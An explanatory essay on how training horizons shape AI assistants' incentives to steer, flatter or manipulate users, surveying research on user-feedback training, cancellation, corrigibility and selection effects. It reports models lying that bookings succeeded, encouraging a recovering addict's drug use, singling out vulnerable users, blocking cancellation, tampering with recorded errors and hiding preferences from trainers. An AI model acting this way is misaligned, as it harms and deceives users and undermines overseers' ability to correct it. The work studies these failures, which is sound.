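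Corrections also make it hard to tell where one instruction ends and the next begins. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user who wants help with a browser extension. The user asks for an interface, tells the assistant to try something different, reports an error, and then asks for a sample file. These four messages have a single purpose, so they could reasonably count as one instruction or as four. Such exchanges are common. The paper cites an analysis in which users pushed back against assistants' outputs 44% of the time, through corrections and interruptions.

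An assistant that treats each message as a separate instruction would be indifferent to whether its first attempt caused a later error. Developers can make it more helpful by counting messages with the same purpose as one instruction, which gives it a reason to get things right the first time. But this also gives it a reason to influence the user, for example by persuading them that the first attempt was good enough.

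### Where an episode ends

The boundary of an episode can be unclear even though the trainers choose it. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith distinguishes the *intuitive episode*, the stretch of time that developers call an episode, from the *incentivized episode*, the stretch over which training puts pressure on the model. The intuitive episode might be one game of chess or one conversation with a chatbot. The incentivized episode extends as far as the consequences that can affect how training changes the model. If training lasts from January to July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than those six months, but it may be longer than one conversation.

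Language models offer an example at a much smaller scale. A model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time, and developers might call each prediction an episode. But according to Carlsmith, the usual design of these models gives them an incentive during training to use their computation at one token in ways that also help with later ones. The extra layer of selection that can reveal a hidden incentive can also lengthen the incentivized episode. If developers keep whichever copy of an assistant does best in the last of a hundred conversations, they favour any copy whose earlier conversations made the last one easier. None of this settles whether training at a given horizon produces an agent with that horizon.

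Hubinger argues in *AI safety via market making* that per-step myopia should be easier to verify than per-episode myopia. An overseer needs only to detect whether a per-step agent plans over several steps at all. A per-episode agent is allowed to plan, so the overseer must find out whether its planning stops at the end of the episode, which seems much harder. Per-instruction myopia has the same problem, and its boundary may also be vague.

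How far ahead an agent looks can affect its behavior in Hubinger's proposal, where one model predicts what a person will end up thinking about a question and a second earns reward by presenting information that moves the prediction. If the second model looks ahead only one step, it should present everything that pushes in its chosen direction at once. If it looks further ahead, it might release the information in tiny pieces and collect a reward for each.

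An assistant with memory can influence later episodes even if training treats each episode as separate. Suppose each session is one episode and the assistant can save notes for the next. A per-episode assistant gains nothing from making the next session easier, so it has no reason to save either an honest record of the user's tastes or a misleading note such as "doesn't care about hotels". Developers could encourage good notes by rewarding each note for how well later sessions go, but those sessions would then be part of the incentivized episode. The assistant could gain by persuading the user in one session to expect less in the next, even if each session still looked like a separate conversation.

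### What multi-turn training counts

The usual training from human feedback rewards a language model for each response separately. If a step is one message, this is per-step training. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, argue that it produces passive assistants, which answer vague requests directly when they should ask what the user means. Their method scores a response m by simulating how the conversation might continue:

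score of m = expected value of R*(conversation so far, m, next w turns | g)

Here g is the user's goal, which stays fixed throughout the conversation, and w is the number of further turns that count. A second language model plays the user. R* combines success at the task with a judge model's rating of how engaging the conversation is, and subtracts a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write. With w = 0, only the immediate response counts. Wu and colleagues tried windows of one, two and three turns and recommend two as a good balance between performance and the amount of computation.

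Since each conversation has one goal, this is per-instruction training with a moving window. The same kind of window made Lattimore and Hutter's agent wait forever. Versions of the method that simulate conversations during training guard against this, because the model itself takes part in the simulations, and if it always postponed the answer, those conversations would score badly.

The longer horizon makes the assistant more useful. In one test, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words but doesn't say how to treat capitals or punctuation. One response guesses wrong, and another asks the user. Both score zero on immediate task success. With a window of two or three turns, the question scores much higher because the user's answer leads to a correct program. On a separate set of ambiguous questions, the trained model asked for clarification 53% of the time, compared with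 16% for the model it started from. It also asked more often when it didn't need to, answering clear questions directly 72% of the time, down from 90%. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

An agent with the same horizon would also benefit from asking a leading question if its score depended on what the user ended up asking for. Wu and colleagues partly prevent this by comparing the final product with a fixed reference, such as the original article that the simulated user is trying to reproduce, which stays the same even if the assistant persuades the user to want something simpler. The penalty on text gives less protection because an assistant can reduce it by discouraging further discussion, although the rating for engagement may offset the gain.

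Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, score each conversation of up to five user messages once, at the end. Two judge models rate from 0 to 10 how well the conversation meets the simulated user's overall aim, which is hidden from the assistant. All the assistant's responses share that rating. The episode is the whole conversation and contains one aim, so per-episode and per-instruction training are the same here.

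Suh and colleagues describe the user as the part of the environment that determines what happens next, so the assistant learns from how the user reacts. It can learn only the reactions that its simulated user displays. Human participants preferred an assistant trained with a role-playing language model as the simulated user to the untrained version in only 51% of comparisons, but in 58% when the simulator had learned from real users' messages. A more realistic simulator could also teach an assistant to steer real people more effectively, if the reward favoured steering.

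Naous and colleagues' simulated user privately rates the assistant's last response from 1 to 5 before writing each message, and these ratings can serve as the reward in multi-turn training. Adding or averaging them over a conversation trains the assistant per episode on something close to real-time reward. The first four responses influence how the user rates the fifth, so an assistant could gain by lowering expectations early. A judge who holds the original aim fixed leaves less room for this, even over the same number of turns.

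What falls within the horizon then depends on how broadly the trainers describe the aim. Suh and colleagues get aims by asking a language model to summarise real conversations. If the summary of the York session were "find a train to York", the hotel would lie outside the instruction, and a per-instruction assistant would compare 10 with 8. If it were "plan a weekend in York", the train and the hotel would belong to one instruction. If the user also scored each answer immediately, the assistant would compare 14 with 18 and steer.

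## What influence on the user still pays within a single instruction?

Per-instruction myopia removes the motive for costly steering, in which an assistant accepts a lower score now in exchange for easier requests later. It doesn't stop influence that raises the score on the present instruction. In profitable steering, the answer that dismisses hotel comparisons earns 11 points and the plain answer earns 10, so an assistant that gives the later hotel request no weight still chooses the steering answer. Partway through a task, an assistant can also protect its score by making the task hard to cancel.

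### Answers that please now and steer later

Carroll and colleagues give an example of influence that is rewarded immediately, in which clickbait gets the user's next click but leaves them disillusioned. A recommender that looks at least two steps ahead and replans at every step always shows ordinary news instead.

When a short episode has a fixed end, the best policy is to show news until the last step and then clickbait, because disillusionment after scoring stops doesn't lower the score. Similarly, suppose an assistant can oversell a hotel, gaining 1 point now and losing 4 at the next booking. Over a session of three bookings, it earns 30 points by being honest throughout and 31 by overselling only the last hotel. A per-instruction assistant oversells whenever it can, because every request is the last in its episode.

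Developers who lengthen a recommender's horizon to get rid of clickbait may cause worse behavior. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that shows clickbait when its horizon is one step. With a long horizon, it stops showing clickbait and gets its users addicted instead, because training then covers enough steps for the habit to form and increase the recommender's reward.

The timing of the rating matters as much as the horizon. So far, users in the York example have judged the train recommendation by the standards they had when they asked for it. In practice, people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. Carroll and colleagues call the extreme version of this the *final reward* objective, under which the user's standards at the end of an episode apply to everything in it. In a one-step episode, Bob would rate the conspiracy theory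 at +100 once converted, and his original −100 would not count, so an agent that looks one step ahead would convert him. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective, because annotators compare responses in retrospect.

Steering that would otherwise lower the assistant's score can raise it in the same way. A user persuaded by the digression about hotels may judge it to have been good advice and award 11 points instead of 8. The assistant then has a reason to steer, even though its horizon is no longer than before.

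### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them, is the most familiar example of pleasing a user immediately. It can also affect later requests, since a user who is told that a weak itinerary is excellent has little reason to ask for a better one. Researchers have mostly blamed *preference training*, in which developers adjust a model towards the responses people prefer, because people often prefer to be told they are right.

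In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The tests measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it echoes the user's opinions, and how far it protects the user's self-image when giving personal advice. Before preference training, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it had afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Much of the rise on the advice test came earlier, when developers trained the models on example conversations. SmolLM3, the smallest of the three, went from 41% to 77% at that stage.

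If a model has copied flattery from its examples, shortening the horizon of its later training won't remove the habit. Myopia limits which results training rewards, and these models were flattering people before anyone rewarded them for approval. But the study covers only small models, of at most 8 billion parameters, whose developers used ordinary preference data. It doesn't show what happens when developers reward a model directly for pleasing the person it is talking to.

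### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried this with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training and behaved well in most of their tests. The model talked with the simulated users, and other language models supplied the users' ratings. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the best-rated conversations and avoid the worst-rated ones. They repeated the process with new conversations from the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

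Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, the model told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that a small dose would help him through a critic's visit. On politics, it agreed with whatever the user seemed to believe, including that violence is necessary. When users asked whether to do something risky for the first time, it left out the dangers. The simulated users who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation.

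The booking conversations come closest to York. The booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This steering took place within a single instruction, and the model gained from it because it couldn't fulfill the request but could make the user stop wanting the trip.

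At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by making only 2% of users vulnerable in this way and adding notes to the model's memory that hinted at each user's character. The model learned to encourage the worst impulses of the vulnerable 2% and give everyone else sound advice. In one comparison, two versions of a man who had shouted at his staff and his wife sent it the same message. It praised the "independent" version for facing the problem and advised the "gullible" one to assert his dominance. Further experiments, in which half the users were vulnerable, suggested that a model could also identify them by arbitrary traits, by subtle differences in their first message or by how they replied to the model, though it made more mistakes in some of these experiments.

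Two attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Williams and colleagues first added standard safety examples to the training data, making up as much as 75% of it in some runs. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. They then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before they were used in training. Vetoes often helped, but none of the methods they tried was best in every setting. In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it began talking users out of them instead. When a user who wanted a film festival pass worried about reading subtitles, the model agreed that subtitles were tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, which a judge can easily mistake for considerate advice.

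Training at horizons of one or two steps was enough to produce these behaviors. Longer horizons of up to ten steps did not make the models noticeably more harmful, but Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence about whether longer horizons are more dangerous. They also let some models reason privately before answering. A few passages of this reasoning looked like deliberate manipulation, but mostly the models justified whatever the training had rewarded. An assistant can therefore steer people without planning to, and a check for long-term planning would miss it. The main weakness of the experiments is that language models played all the users. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as a small share of real users would reward such answers.

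### When steering makes no difference to the score

In free steering, the assistant can add a passing phrase against comparing hotels, and the train recommendation scores 10 with or without it. A per-instruction assistant has no motive to add the phrase or leave it out, so something other than the score determines what it does. The choice could be random, in which case half the users see the phrase. It could also come from a habit the model picked up from example conversations, as sycophancy seems to, or from a lasting preference for undemanding users, which would make the assistant steer whenever the scores tie. The trainers would see the same scores in all three cases.

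They could break the tie by taking off a tenth of a point whenever the assistant steers. This works only if graders recognise steering, and the festival example suggests they will miss the subtle kind. To deter steering that raises the score, the penalty would have to exceed a full point, and graders who applied it by mistake would then discourage honest advice.

### One conversation against eight weeks

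A field experiment from November 2026, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gives some idea of how much passing remarks influence real people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to a version with a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The chatbot was to do this only in passing, at most once per conversation, and when the subject fitted naturally. The remaining participants kept the normal chatbot for the next eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

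The single open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. Eight weeks of covert remarks moved it by 1 point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations and the covert remarks had an effect of 0.034, which was just statistically significant.

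The covert version brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. This rarity explains only part of why it persuaded people less than the open conversation did. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert arguments moved the people who received them by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier chats had offered many openings received more than twice as many arguments as those whose chats had offered few, but were no more persuaded. Length may matter, since the sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one.

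In this experiment, persuasion was strong within one sitting and weak when it needed weeks to work. A short horizon rules out only the slower kind, so on this evidence myopia offers the least protection where people are easiest to persuade.

Whether a per-instruction assistant would have a reason to argue so openly depends on what the user has asked. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from the covert conversations and generated new replies under the open instruction. A reward model, which predicts which replies people will like, scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the open ones. An open lecture in answer to an unrelated question would therefore probably lower the assistant's score, and per-instruction myopia discourages steering that does so. But when the user asks for an opinion or has to approve the assistant's work, persuasion may be the quickest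 way to a high score.

The experiment is weaker evidence about agents with long horizons. Its chatbot followed a deliberately restrained instruction, and nobody trained it on whether people changed their minds. A long-horizon agent with that training might find better methods. The participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. And changing a political opinion differs from prompting a hotel request, because the remark in York has to work for only a few minutes. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the day before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. Velez and colleagues caution against reading this as causal, since what people did during the experiment determined who was in this group, but the number fits the idea that small remarks matter most just after people hear them. The 21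 points may fade too, since the survey measured them immediately after the conversation.

Covert persuasion also made its targets more likely to think that the chatbot was biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages during the experiment as everyone else. As with clickbait, only an agent that counts future use has a reason to avoid these effects.

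### Keeping the user from cancelling

A per-instruction assistant prefers the non-refundable room, worth 9, to an ordinary search, worth 7, because the user has a 30% chance of calling off the trip and a cancelled instruction scores 0. That zero comes from judging the result by what the user wanted at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this the *initial reward* objective:

U_IR = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over all steps t.

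The initial-reward objective scores every step by θ₀, the user's state at the beginning, whereas the real-time objective uses the user's state at each step. A user who cancels a booking partway through wants no booking, but the objective still scores the outcome by what they wanted at the start. The assistant therefore scores higher by keeping users from changing their minds or from acting on the change, which is reward lock-in within a single task.

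Carroll and colleagues illustrate this influence with a cooking game in which a robot and a person share a kitchen. The person at first cares about delivering finished soups, not about putting onions in pots, but comes to enjoy whichever job they do. Putting a single onion in a pot would be enough to change their tastes. A robot that judges the whole game by the person's starting tastes therefore has a reason to block them from the pot, even when another onion would help the team. Asking people again later may not fix this, because someone whose tastes an agent has kept fixed may sincerely ask for more of the same.

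Trainers could instead judge the outcome by the user's final standards. A user who has cancelled is content with no room, so the assistant would no longer have a motive to block the cancellation. But this objective would reward the assistant for changing what the user wants, and it is the same objective under which a one-step agent converts Bob.

A narrower fix is to keep the original standards but give a cancelled instruction the 10 points the assistant would have earned by finishing it. The ordinary search is then worth 10, which beats 9, so the assistant leaves the user free to cancel. In this case, any score above about 6.7 for a cancelled instruction would work.

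### When the assistant would rather be cancelled

Ten points is the right award only if the assistant would otherwise have scored 10. On the hard hotel request, where it expects 4, the same award gives it a reason to discourage the user from going to York, much as the models in the booking experiment discouraged their users from travelling.

In general, let v be the score that the assistant expects if the user doesn't cancel, c the score of a cancelled instruction, and p the chance that the user cancels. Working normally is worth

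(1 − p)v + pc = v + p(c − v).

When c is less than v, a higher chance of cancellation lowers this total, so the assistant gains by preventing cancellation. When c is greater than v, it gains by bringing cancellation about. Only c = v removes both motives. The table compares three rewards, assuming that blocking cancellation lowers the quality of the result by one point and that talking the user into cancelling carries no penalty.

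| Request | Score if cancelled | Work normally | Block cancellation | Get the user to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (v = 10) | 0 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Easy (v = 10) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Hard (v = 4) | 0 | 2.8 | 3 | 0 |
| Hard (v = 4) | 10 | 5.8 | 3 | 10 |
| Hard (v = 4) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No fixed cancellation reward suits both requests. The easy one needs more than 6.7 points to deter the non-refundable booking, and the hard one allows no more than 4. The reward must also change with events during an instruction. If an assistant starts with an expected score of 10 and then finds that every suitable room has gone, it would prefer the user to cancel if the reward were still set at its original level. Trainers therefore need an estimate of v at the moment the user cancels. If they rely on the assistant's own reports, the assistant can gain by exaggerating how well the work was going.

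This way of scoring is an instance of *utility indifference*, a proposal for AI systems that people need to be able to switch off. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a guard who will blow up an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI could take control of the detonator or the guard, so Armstrong considers making the AI indifferent to being blown up instead. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) address agents that have default incentives to resist shutdown. According to *New paper* (2014), MIRI's announcement of the work, they looked for utility functions that would make an agent shut down safely when someone presses a button, without giving it an incentive to prevent or cause the press. Rescoring a cancelled instruction at v likewise removes the agent's incentive to prevent or cause a press of the cancel button.

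Arbital's *Utility indifference* also requires that the agent want to keep the switch in working order. Indifference alone doesn't provide this because, as in free steering, having no motive to interfere doesn't give the agent a motive to protect. An assistant that gets the same reward whether or not the user cancels has no reason to check for new messages while it books, and if checking reduces its reward even slightly, it has a reason not to.

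*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) breaks the tie with a small bonus. It gives an agent a way to reject changes to its goals without penalty, rewards each action as though the agent had rejected the changes, and adds the bonus if the agent accepts them. In the York example, a bonus of 0.1 makes the easy search worth 10.1 to an assistant that accepts cancellation and 10 to one that would ignore it, while the non-refundable room is worth at most 9.1. The assistant gets the bonus for being willing to stop, whether or not the user cancels, so it gains nothing by provoking a cancellation of the hard request. The trainers still have to work out what carrying on would have been worth, and the user has to trust an assistant that could ignore a cancellation but has a slight incentive not to.

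An agent that actively wants to stop has a different safety profile. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, partly because their attempts to reach that goal could reveal dangerous abilities. They consider the objection that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, and argue that developers can overcome this problem. The objection is a more everyday concern for an assistant, because talking a user out of booking a hotel takes no dangerous ability and the result looks like a change of mind.

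The trainers could also give the assistant no preference between finishing and being cancelled. It would compare ways of finishing with one another, and ways of stopping with one another, but never a way of finishing with a way of stopping. It would then not book the non-refundable room, because that makes a finished job worse (9 instead of 10) and the higher chance of finishing doesn't count as a benefit. It would also gain nothing by talking the user out of the hard request. The trainers would no longer need to estimate v, but the assistant would still have no reason to avoid blocking cancellation in a way that leaves the quality of its work unchanged, such as booking an equally good room that happens to be non-refundable.

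## Does training with a discount factor of zero produce an agent that ignores the future?

The agents discussed so far have the horizons their definitions give them, but developers can't directly set the horizon of a trained agent. They can set γ = 0 in training and hope to get an agent that won't give a worse answer now in exchange for an easier request later. In simple experiments, plain learning methods mostly produce agents that behave this way. The known failures tend to come from outside the learning rule, such as from how developers choose which trained copy to keep.

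### Where the credit goes

In *Partial Agency*, Demski explains why training on one case at a time should discourage such trades. Suppose a neural network answers a series of training questions, and a slightly worse answer to one question would make a later question much easier. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each part of the network according to how it affected the error on the current question. The parts that answer the easier question get the credit for it. The parts that made it easier are only penalized for the earlier, worse answer, so training weakens them. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this by passing credit back to earlier actions, but it doesn't do so when γ = 0.

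In costly steering, let q be the probability that the assistant gives the steering answer. Its expected score is 10 − 2q on the train request and 4 + 6q on the hotel request. Each increase in q therefore changes the total that training counts at a rate of

−2 + 6γ.

The rate is +4 with γ = 1, so the habit of steering grows, and −2 with γ = 0, so the habit shrinks. In free steering, the rate at γ = 0 is zero, so training leaves the habit unchanged. In profitable steering, it is +1, so training with γ = 0 teaches the assistant to steer.

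The argument assumes that one part of the network causes the loss and another produces the gain. Suppose instead that a single tendency to hurry the user along produces both the remark against comparing hotels, which loses 2 points, and a quick booking, which earns 3 points more than a careful search would. Both effects are immediate, so even training at γ = 0 could strengthen the tendency. Demski thinks this situation is fragile. If another part of the network also learns to book quickly, the tendency to hurry adds less and less to the booking score but still loses 2 points on the train request. Demski compares the other part to a parasite because it benefits from the manipulation without losing points for it.

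Demski also says that the argument doesn't rule out an *inner optimiser*, a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. If one planning process both makes the sacrifice and exploits the result, that process gets all the credit, and simpler parts of the network may not represent the strategy well enough to compete. An inner optimiser could also give short-sighted answers throughout training while having longer-term goals.

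In the comments, Wei Dai pointed out that a model trained on one question at a time might come to aim at a low recorded error, and a capable one could then tamper with the record instead of answering well. Such a model would be short-sighted in time but still dangerous. Another commenter thought training was more likely to produce simple goals, much as evolution gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a concern for their DNA. But if the training data are varied enough, a model with a simple goal may eventually score worse than one that aims at a low recorded error.

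### Two tests with a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues built two very small problems to test which learning methods keep such incentives hidden. In each problem, a learner can give up reward now to get more later, and it fails the test if it does.

In the first test, the learner guesses two random numbers at every step, each with an average of zero, and its penalty is the squared error. For the current step, the best guess for both is zero. But if its guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected penalty now and makes the first number easy to predict at the next step.

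The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the agent plays against its own previous move, which it can't see.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting earns it half a point more now and lowers its next reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −1/2. Cooperating gives a higher discounted return if γ is greater than 1/2, so an agent trained at γ = 0 should defect. The name "cooperation" is misleadingly friendly, because cooperating in this game corresponds to costly steering, in which the agent accepts less now to put itself in a better position later.

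Plain learners passed both tests. They guessed close to zero and defected, and their behaviour very rarely showed a hidden incentive.

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common way to tune learning systems. It trains many copies in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each copy still learned at γ = 0 from the same rewards, and copies were ranked only by their reward at the last step of each interval. With large populations, many agents nevertheless learned to cooperate, and in the prediction test many learned to guess too high. These behaviors were most common when the intervals were short, which gives selection more chances to act, and when the population was large, which makes it more likely that some copy cooperates by chance.

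### How the learners came to cooperate

One cause is that selection can act over a longer period than learning. If ten steps pass between comparisons, a copy that always cooperates benefits from its earlier cooperation and scores 0 on the last step, while a copy that always defects scores −1/2. The outer process therefore keeps the cooperator, even though each copy's learning rule penalised every cooperative move. To test this explanation, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer learner that maximised total reward over each interval. Agents then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step.

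That can't be the only cause, because population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared the copies after every step. The second cause is a correlation between past and present moves. A copy that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to have a high score when the copies are compared, even though its present move lowered that score.

An example with five copies shows how this protects cooperation by making defection raise a copy's score for one step and lower it afterwards. All five are cooperating and scoring 0 when the first copy switches to defection. It scores 1/2, so the outer process copies it over the second. At the next step the second copy scores 1/2, but the first scores −1/2 because it defected on the previous step. The second copy therefore replaces the first, which changes nothing because both are defectors. One step later both defectors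 score −1/2 and the three cooperators still score 0, so a cooperator replaces one of the defectors.

Correlation can also mislead a learner that has no outer process. Q-learning estimates the reward each action brings, and at γ = 0 that estimate is an average of immediate rewards. If past moves were evenly mixed, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would defect. But an agent that usually repeats itself mostly sees defections that follow defections, which score −1/2, and cooperation that follows cooperation, which scores 0. The two estimates can then stay almost equal. In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in detail, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

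This experiment shows that γ = 0 can fail on its own, but it gives little reason to expect this often. In the full set of 30 runs, 10 agents mostly cooperated, and only when each agent started with one artificial memory of a badly rewarded defection and began the game as if it had just cooperated. Without this start, every agent learned to defect. Cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, so it wasn't just a result of slow learning. The evidence that outer selection can undo short-sighted training is much stronger.

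### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which places several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then raises the score of whichever rival arrives next, so the outer process no longer favours the cooperator. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain learners, although cooperation still reached 20% in one condition with ten learners and a comparison after every step. Swapping also fixed all 30 runs of Q-learning.

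It did not work in a more realistic simulation, in which a recommender predicted which news articles ten types of user would click. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. The audience was therefore certain to change, and the experiment tested whether outer selection would increase that change. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, their users' interests shifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly good before selection can favor it for changing its audience.

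Context swapping made no significant difference to these shifts. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the environment diverge. A recommender that fits an audience of mostly sports fans, for example, is a poor fit for one that mostly follows politics. Without population-based training, swapping mainly slowed learning. Real users also diverge as they use a system, so the simulation is probably a better guide to assistants than the two small tests.

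### Choosing a model by how many users stay

Developers who train several assistants and release the one whose users stay longest are running an outer process of this kind, whether or not they think of it as training. So are developers who choose between prompts or training runs this way. Suppose two versions of an assistant are trained at γ = 0, and one of them has picked up the passing phrase from free steering. Training does not distinguish between them, but the plain version's session total is 14 and the steering version's is 20. If the developers keep the version with the higher session total, or if satisfied users return more often, they will probably keep the one that steers.

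Choosing once is a weak form of selection. Picking the best of eight candidates conveys at most three bits of information, which is far too little to build an elaborate strategy but enough to keep a habit that one candidate already has. Repeated choices add up, especially if each new version starts from the last winner. The result may still be only a habit, because selection keeps whatever happened to raise retention, whether or not the model understands why it worked.

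*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models this kind of selection mathematically. It considers a *lineage*, such as the deployed copies of a model or the successive versions of an agent, in which the copies that people reward survive into the next generation. All copies face the same circumstances in a given generation, so if they all take an action that goes unrewarded, none of them survives. Selection therefore favours whatever makes the lineage grow over many generations, which can differ from what pays best in each one. In the simplest all-or-nothing case, suppose people reward action A with probability p and the alternative otherwise, and a share f of the copies takes action A. Apart from a constant, the long-run growth rate is

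p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

which is highest when f = p. If p = 0.7, training each copy on its immediate reward teaches it always to choose A, and a lineage of such copies dies out the first time people reward the alternative. Selection over generations favours a lineage that chooses A only 70% of the time. The model is a simplification, but it shows that selection can settle on a policy that zero-discount training would never teach.

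Developers can limit the problem by comparing candidates on immediate ratings alone and giving up retention as a measure. They could also assign a candidate at random to each instruction instead of each user, as in context swapping. In costly steering, both candidates would then get the same mixture of easy and hard hotel requests, worth 7 points on average if they book equally well. The plain version would total 17 and the steering version 15. This removes steering's advantage from the comparison, but the winner will still deal with the same users day after day once developers release it.

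### A long-term score inside an immediate reward

A system can also have γ = 0 and a reward that already includes the future. In 2016, YouTube's recommender optimized for the time a user spent watching during a whole session. Such a recommender can pick whichever video has the highest predicted session time, without planning a sequence. Its engineers could fairly call it short-sighted, but the reward depends on what the user and the recommender do for the rest of the session.

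Retraining turns this into long-term optimisation. Suppose the York assistant chooses each answer by its predicted effect on the session total, and the first version happens to give the steering answer in a few sessions. In the records, those sessions totalled 18 and the others 14. Engineers retrain the predictor on these records, and the next version gives the steering answer whenever it can. In each round of retraining, engineers estimate how well the current policy does over the long term, and choosing the answer with the highest prediction then improves the policy. If the predictions are accurate enough and users' behaviour doesn't drift, repeating these two steps leads to the same policy as full reinforcement learning with a long horizon.

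In practice, predictions contain errors, users change and companies filter the results before showing them, so nobody knows how close real systems come to this limit. But γ does not show how far ahead a system is effectively optimising. A better guide is the longest period covered by any score used to train or select it. MONA deliberately includes a forecast in the immediate reward, through its overseer's judgement of each step.

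### Long-term goals from short-term rewards

Language models may come to care about the future in other ways, because they learn from human writing and may understand that they are in training. A model asked to write as a travel agent who wants loyal customers may imitate that agent's concern for next year's bookings, even though it was never rewarded for them. Long-term goals may also be simpler to represent, because they need no end date. If "satisfy the user" and "satisfy the user until this message ends" earn the same reward in training, the model may learn the first.

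Deceptive alignment is a more worrying way that training at γ = 0 could produce an agent that cares about the future. Suppose an assistant has come to prefer short itineraries and knows that its trainers will correct this if they notice. If it cares only about the present answer, it gives the short itinerary and loses points. If it also cared about later answers, it would have a reason to hide the preference for now, and its present answer would score higher. Training could then reinforce concern for the future because that concern raises the immediate reward.

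Training could instead remove the preference for short itineraries, which would raise the score just as well. The argument therefore depends on which change is easier for gradient descent to make. If the trainers' aims are complicated, extending the horizon of an existing goal may take a smaller adjustment than replacing the goal. This is a conjecture, and the experiments with small learners provide no evidence about it because none of those learners could know that it was in training.

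### Testing whether a language model steers itself

A language model first learns by predicting existing text one token at a time. During this stage its predictions don't affect the text that follows, so it can't make later tokens easier to predict. It can do so when developers train it further on its own text and rate whole responses.

Researchers looked for signs of this in InstructGPT, an early family of OpenAI models trained on people's ratings. More than a thousand prompts asked for a random choice between two answers, labelled A and B, one polite and the other offensive or false. An unbiased model would choose each label half the time. The original GPT-3 models came close to this, but three of the four InstructGPT models clearly favoured the label of the polite answer. The labels themselves were inoffensive, so the researchers at first concluded that the models were avoiding words they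 would have to write later.

They then noticed a simpler explanation. The offensive answer was already in the prompt next to its label, so a model that never looked beyond the next token could have learned to avoid letters beside offensive text. A better test would vary whether the model expects to repeat the answer it chooses. If it avoids the letter mainly when it expects to write out the offensive words, it is probably taking later tokens into account.

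A model can look ahead without sacrificing present performance for later gains. To choose between "a" and "an", for example, it has to anticipate the word that follows, but doing so improves its prediction of the current word.

### How far ahead language models look

An experiment from 2024 measured the sacrifice itself. Ordinary training, as Carlsmith pointed out, gives a language model a reason to use its computation at one word to help with later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this *pre-caching* when the computation does nothing for the present word. The alternative is that the computations most useful for the present word happen to help later as well, and they call these *breadcrumbs*. If θᵢ stands for the model's parameters as used at position i, and ℓⱼ for its error at position j, ordinary training follows the sum of

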